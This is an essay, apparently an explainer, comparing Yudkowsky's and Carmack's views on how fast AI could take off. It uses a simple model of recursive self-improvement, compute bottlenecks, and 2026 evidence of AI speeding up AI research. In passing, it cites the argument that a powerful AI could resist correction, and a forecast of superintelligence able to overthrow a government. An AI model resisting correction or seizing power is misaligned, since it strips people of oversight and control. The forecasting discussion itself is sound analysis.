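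Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for a nearer-term forecast on which they disagreed. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. This favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, but it is only one result and concerns progress before AGI.

The argument in Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, depends less on a fast takeoff. The book's main scenario features an AI that runs on 200,000 GPUs, far more than Carmack expected the first AGI to need. They argue that engineers must get an AI's goals right before it is powerful enough to resist correction, because they will not get a second try. A takeoff lasting several years would not remove that problem.

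| | Yudkowsky | Carmack |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Better methods could get far more ability from existing machines | The first AGI needs thousands of GPUs, and new data centres take years |
| Warning signs | Few that people will agree on in advance | Animal-like behaviour, then a toddler-like learner |
| Number of systems | One AI or project pulls far ahead | Many human-level workers for hire |
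| Time to respond | Weeks or hours, as he put it in 2008 | Enough to debate safety after the toddler stage, with no figure given |

Carmack didn't mention self-improvement in his 2022 answer to Fridman, his 2023 interview with Dallas Innovates, or his notes for the 2025 talk. He has written a great deal on social media, however, and may have discussed it there, so the gap in his 2022 answer may not be a gap in his whole case.

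### A simple model of self-improvement

Let A be the level of an AI's software, meaning how much research it can do on fixed hardware. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

A = E^r

and that AIs do all the research, so that E grows at rate A. The exponent r represents the returns on research. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the level of the software. If r is higher, the level more than doubles.

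Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last, but the AIs now work twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. That is 13% less time than the previous doubling if r = 1.25, and 19% more if r = 0.8.

If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.25, the infinite series of doublings takes about 93 months. Mathematically, A then becomes infinite, though some physical limit would stop it first. The first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take 46 of those months. The next five take 23, and the five after that take less than 12. People would see several years of accelerating progress before the fastest growth, so even a runaway loop can begin with a gradual takeoff.

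The total depends just as much on the first doubling. If it took three months, the whole series would last about 23 months. At the sixfold annual gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, efficiency doubles about every 4.6 months, which would give a total of about three years. This total is only an illustration, because people and growing amounts of compute produced the sixfold gain. Yudkowsky needs a very short first doubling or a much higher r to get a takeoff of weeks. Carmack could accept that AI will improve AI and still expect the process to take years.

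### Compute for experiments

The model leaves out the compute that researchers need to test their ideas, and Carmack's hardware premise could matter most here. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple formula in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. A company with a fixed number of GPUs must then quadruple its research labour to double its rate of progress.

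In the model, the AIs' effort now grows as the square root of A, so each doubling of A makes research only 1.41 times as fast. With r = 1.25, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so progress slows. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

| Assumptions, with a first doubling of 12 months | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.25, no limit on experiments | 13% shorter | 46 months |
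| r = 1, no limit on experiments | The same | 60 months |
| r = 0.8, no limit on experiments | 19% longer | 87 months |
| r = 1.25, fixed compute for experiments | 23% longer | 95 months |

Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of A halved that compute, the same GPUs could run twice as many experiments, and the limit would disappear from the model.

Some methods are worthwhile only in large training runs, which researchers cannot shrink to save compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Past progress may have come partly from growing compute that made such techniques worthwhile, and that source of progress would end in a data centre of fixed size. Davidson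 thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure progress every few months, and compute does not grow enough in that time to inflate their measurements much.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that from January 2027 companies use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable, compared with 64% in their example of a company's accounts. They roughly estimate that this deliberate shortage would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If they are right, scarce compute does slow AI progress, but even a severe shortage would not cause the many years of delay that Carmack's argument suggests.

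### A short program and a few missing ideas

Carmack's belief that AGI needs only a short program and a few more ideas is somewhat at odds with a gradual takeoff. He told Fridman that each missing idea might fit on the back of an envelope, and that one person could write the whole program. He suggested that a single individual might have more leverage now than at any other time in history. If he is right, AGI might appear suddenly when somebody finds the last idea.

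Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, starts from premises similar to Carmack's but comes much closer to Yudkowsky's conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has yet discovered and that large language models lack. Like Carmack, he points to the small size of the human genome, and he adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. An AI with the same core could likewise teach itself new fields without engineers adapting it to each one.

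Byrnes guesses that somebody could train a human-level AI of this kind from scratch on about one gaming GPU. He thinks that once this kind of AI did anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further research might be enough to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He says the forecast *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He expects a sharp takeoff even without recursive self-improvement, because so little work would remain after the main discovery.

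Carmack's best reply, reconstructed here from his other statements, is that a short program may still need enormous amounts of compute and experience. The genome is small, but it specifies an enormous brain that still has to learn through childhood. A short program might also leave little to improve once the last idea was in place. Further gains would then have to come from hardware and teaching, which take time. Carmack also told Dallas Innovates that the leading AI companies could reproduce one another's work within a couple of months, so no company would stay ahead for long.

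This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a short program must lead to a sudden takeoff. It is weaker against Byrnes's estimate of compute. Carmack himself calls brains slow and sloppy, and they run on only about 20 watts, so he has reason to expect the hardware requirement to fall a long way. The point about rivals is also weaker than it looks. They can quickly copy an announced idea, but a company could keep the last idea secret, and in a fast takeoff even a two-month lead might be decisive.

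### The evidence of 2026

The most direct evidence about self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

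Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

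The assessment supports the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, that AI can speed up AI research, but it does not establish the value of r. Even if r were well below 1, research would speed up when AI joined in and slow down later. Only repeated measurements could distinguish a single jump in pace from a self-sustaining acceleration.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Better methods are only one source of progress, so methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Because experiments need compute as well as labour, this takes four to nine times as much labour under her square-root formula. She raises her estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

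On these figures, a tenfold increase in research speed has only doubled the rate of progress, which is good evidence for the kind of limit on acceleration that Carmack's case needs. Cotra still finds the result alarming. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A site with 760,000 H100s running at about 40% of their peak speed could do 10^26 operations in around four days.

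This is a problem for Carmack's argument, because a company that can train a leading model in days does not have to wait years for a new data centre. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A final training run may be fairly small while the experiments behind it use far more compute. If so, hardware could still limit the speed of takeoff by slowing research, rather than by limiting the number of machines on which an AGI can run.

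Naam thinks the forces slowing AI's self-improvement outweigh those driving it. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, so companies have to keep adding resources to maintain their pace. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, which puts him close to Carmack's conclusion, with a better argument for it. But part of his case now looks weaker. He wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, and six weeks later METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. He would have to explain that kind of change, even though it isn't runaway acceleration.

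The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved the other way in the autumn of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He compares AI research with mathematics, where AI solved a famous open problem in 88 hours without seeming especially good at asking deep questions. Mathematicians want understanding as well as answers, but AI companies mainly want to know whether a method works. A persistent system that combines known ideas and tests the results could therefore be even more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians.

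Patel's argument is a particular problem for Carmack, who told Fridman that the missing ideas are probably already in the research literature. Nobody has time to read it all, but searching old papers for useful combinations is the kind of work Patel says AI excels at, so AI might find the last few insights much sooner than people would.

One critic objected that researchers must first turn vague goals into measurements that an AI cannot game, and that this is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measurements already exist, such as loss, which shows how well a model predicts unseen text, and how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, than better model designs did. The data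 improved mostly through filtering and artificial generation, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

His answer is only partly convincing. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. An AI's loss could therefore keep falling while it made slower progress on the abilities that matter most for a takeoff. The video game test is more demanding, and even the best programs described in Carmack's 2025 notes did badly on a similar test.

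Forecasters who know this evidence still disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Christiano defended the gradual view in 2021, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that, without a slowdown, Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. If that happened and world output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would not have been slow by Christiano's definition.
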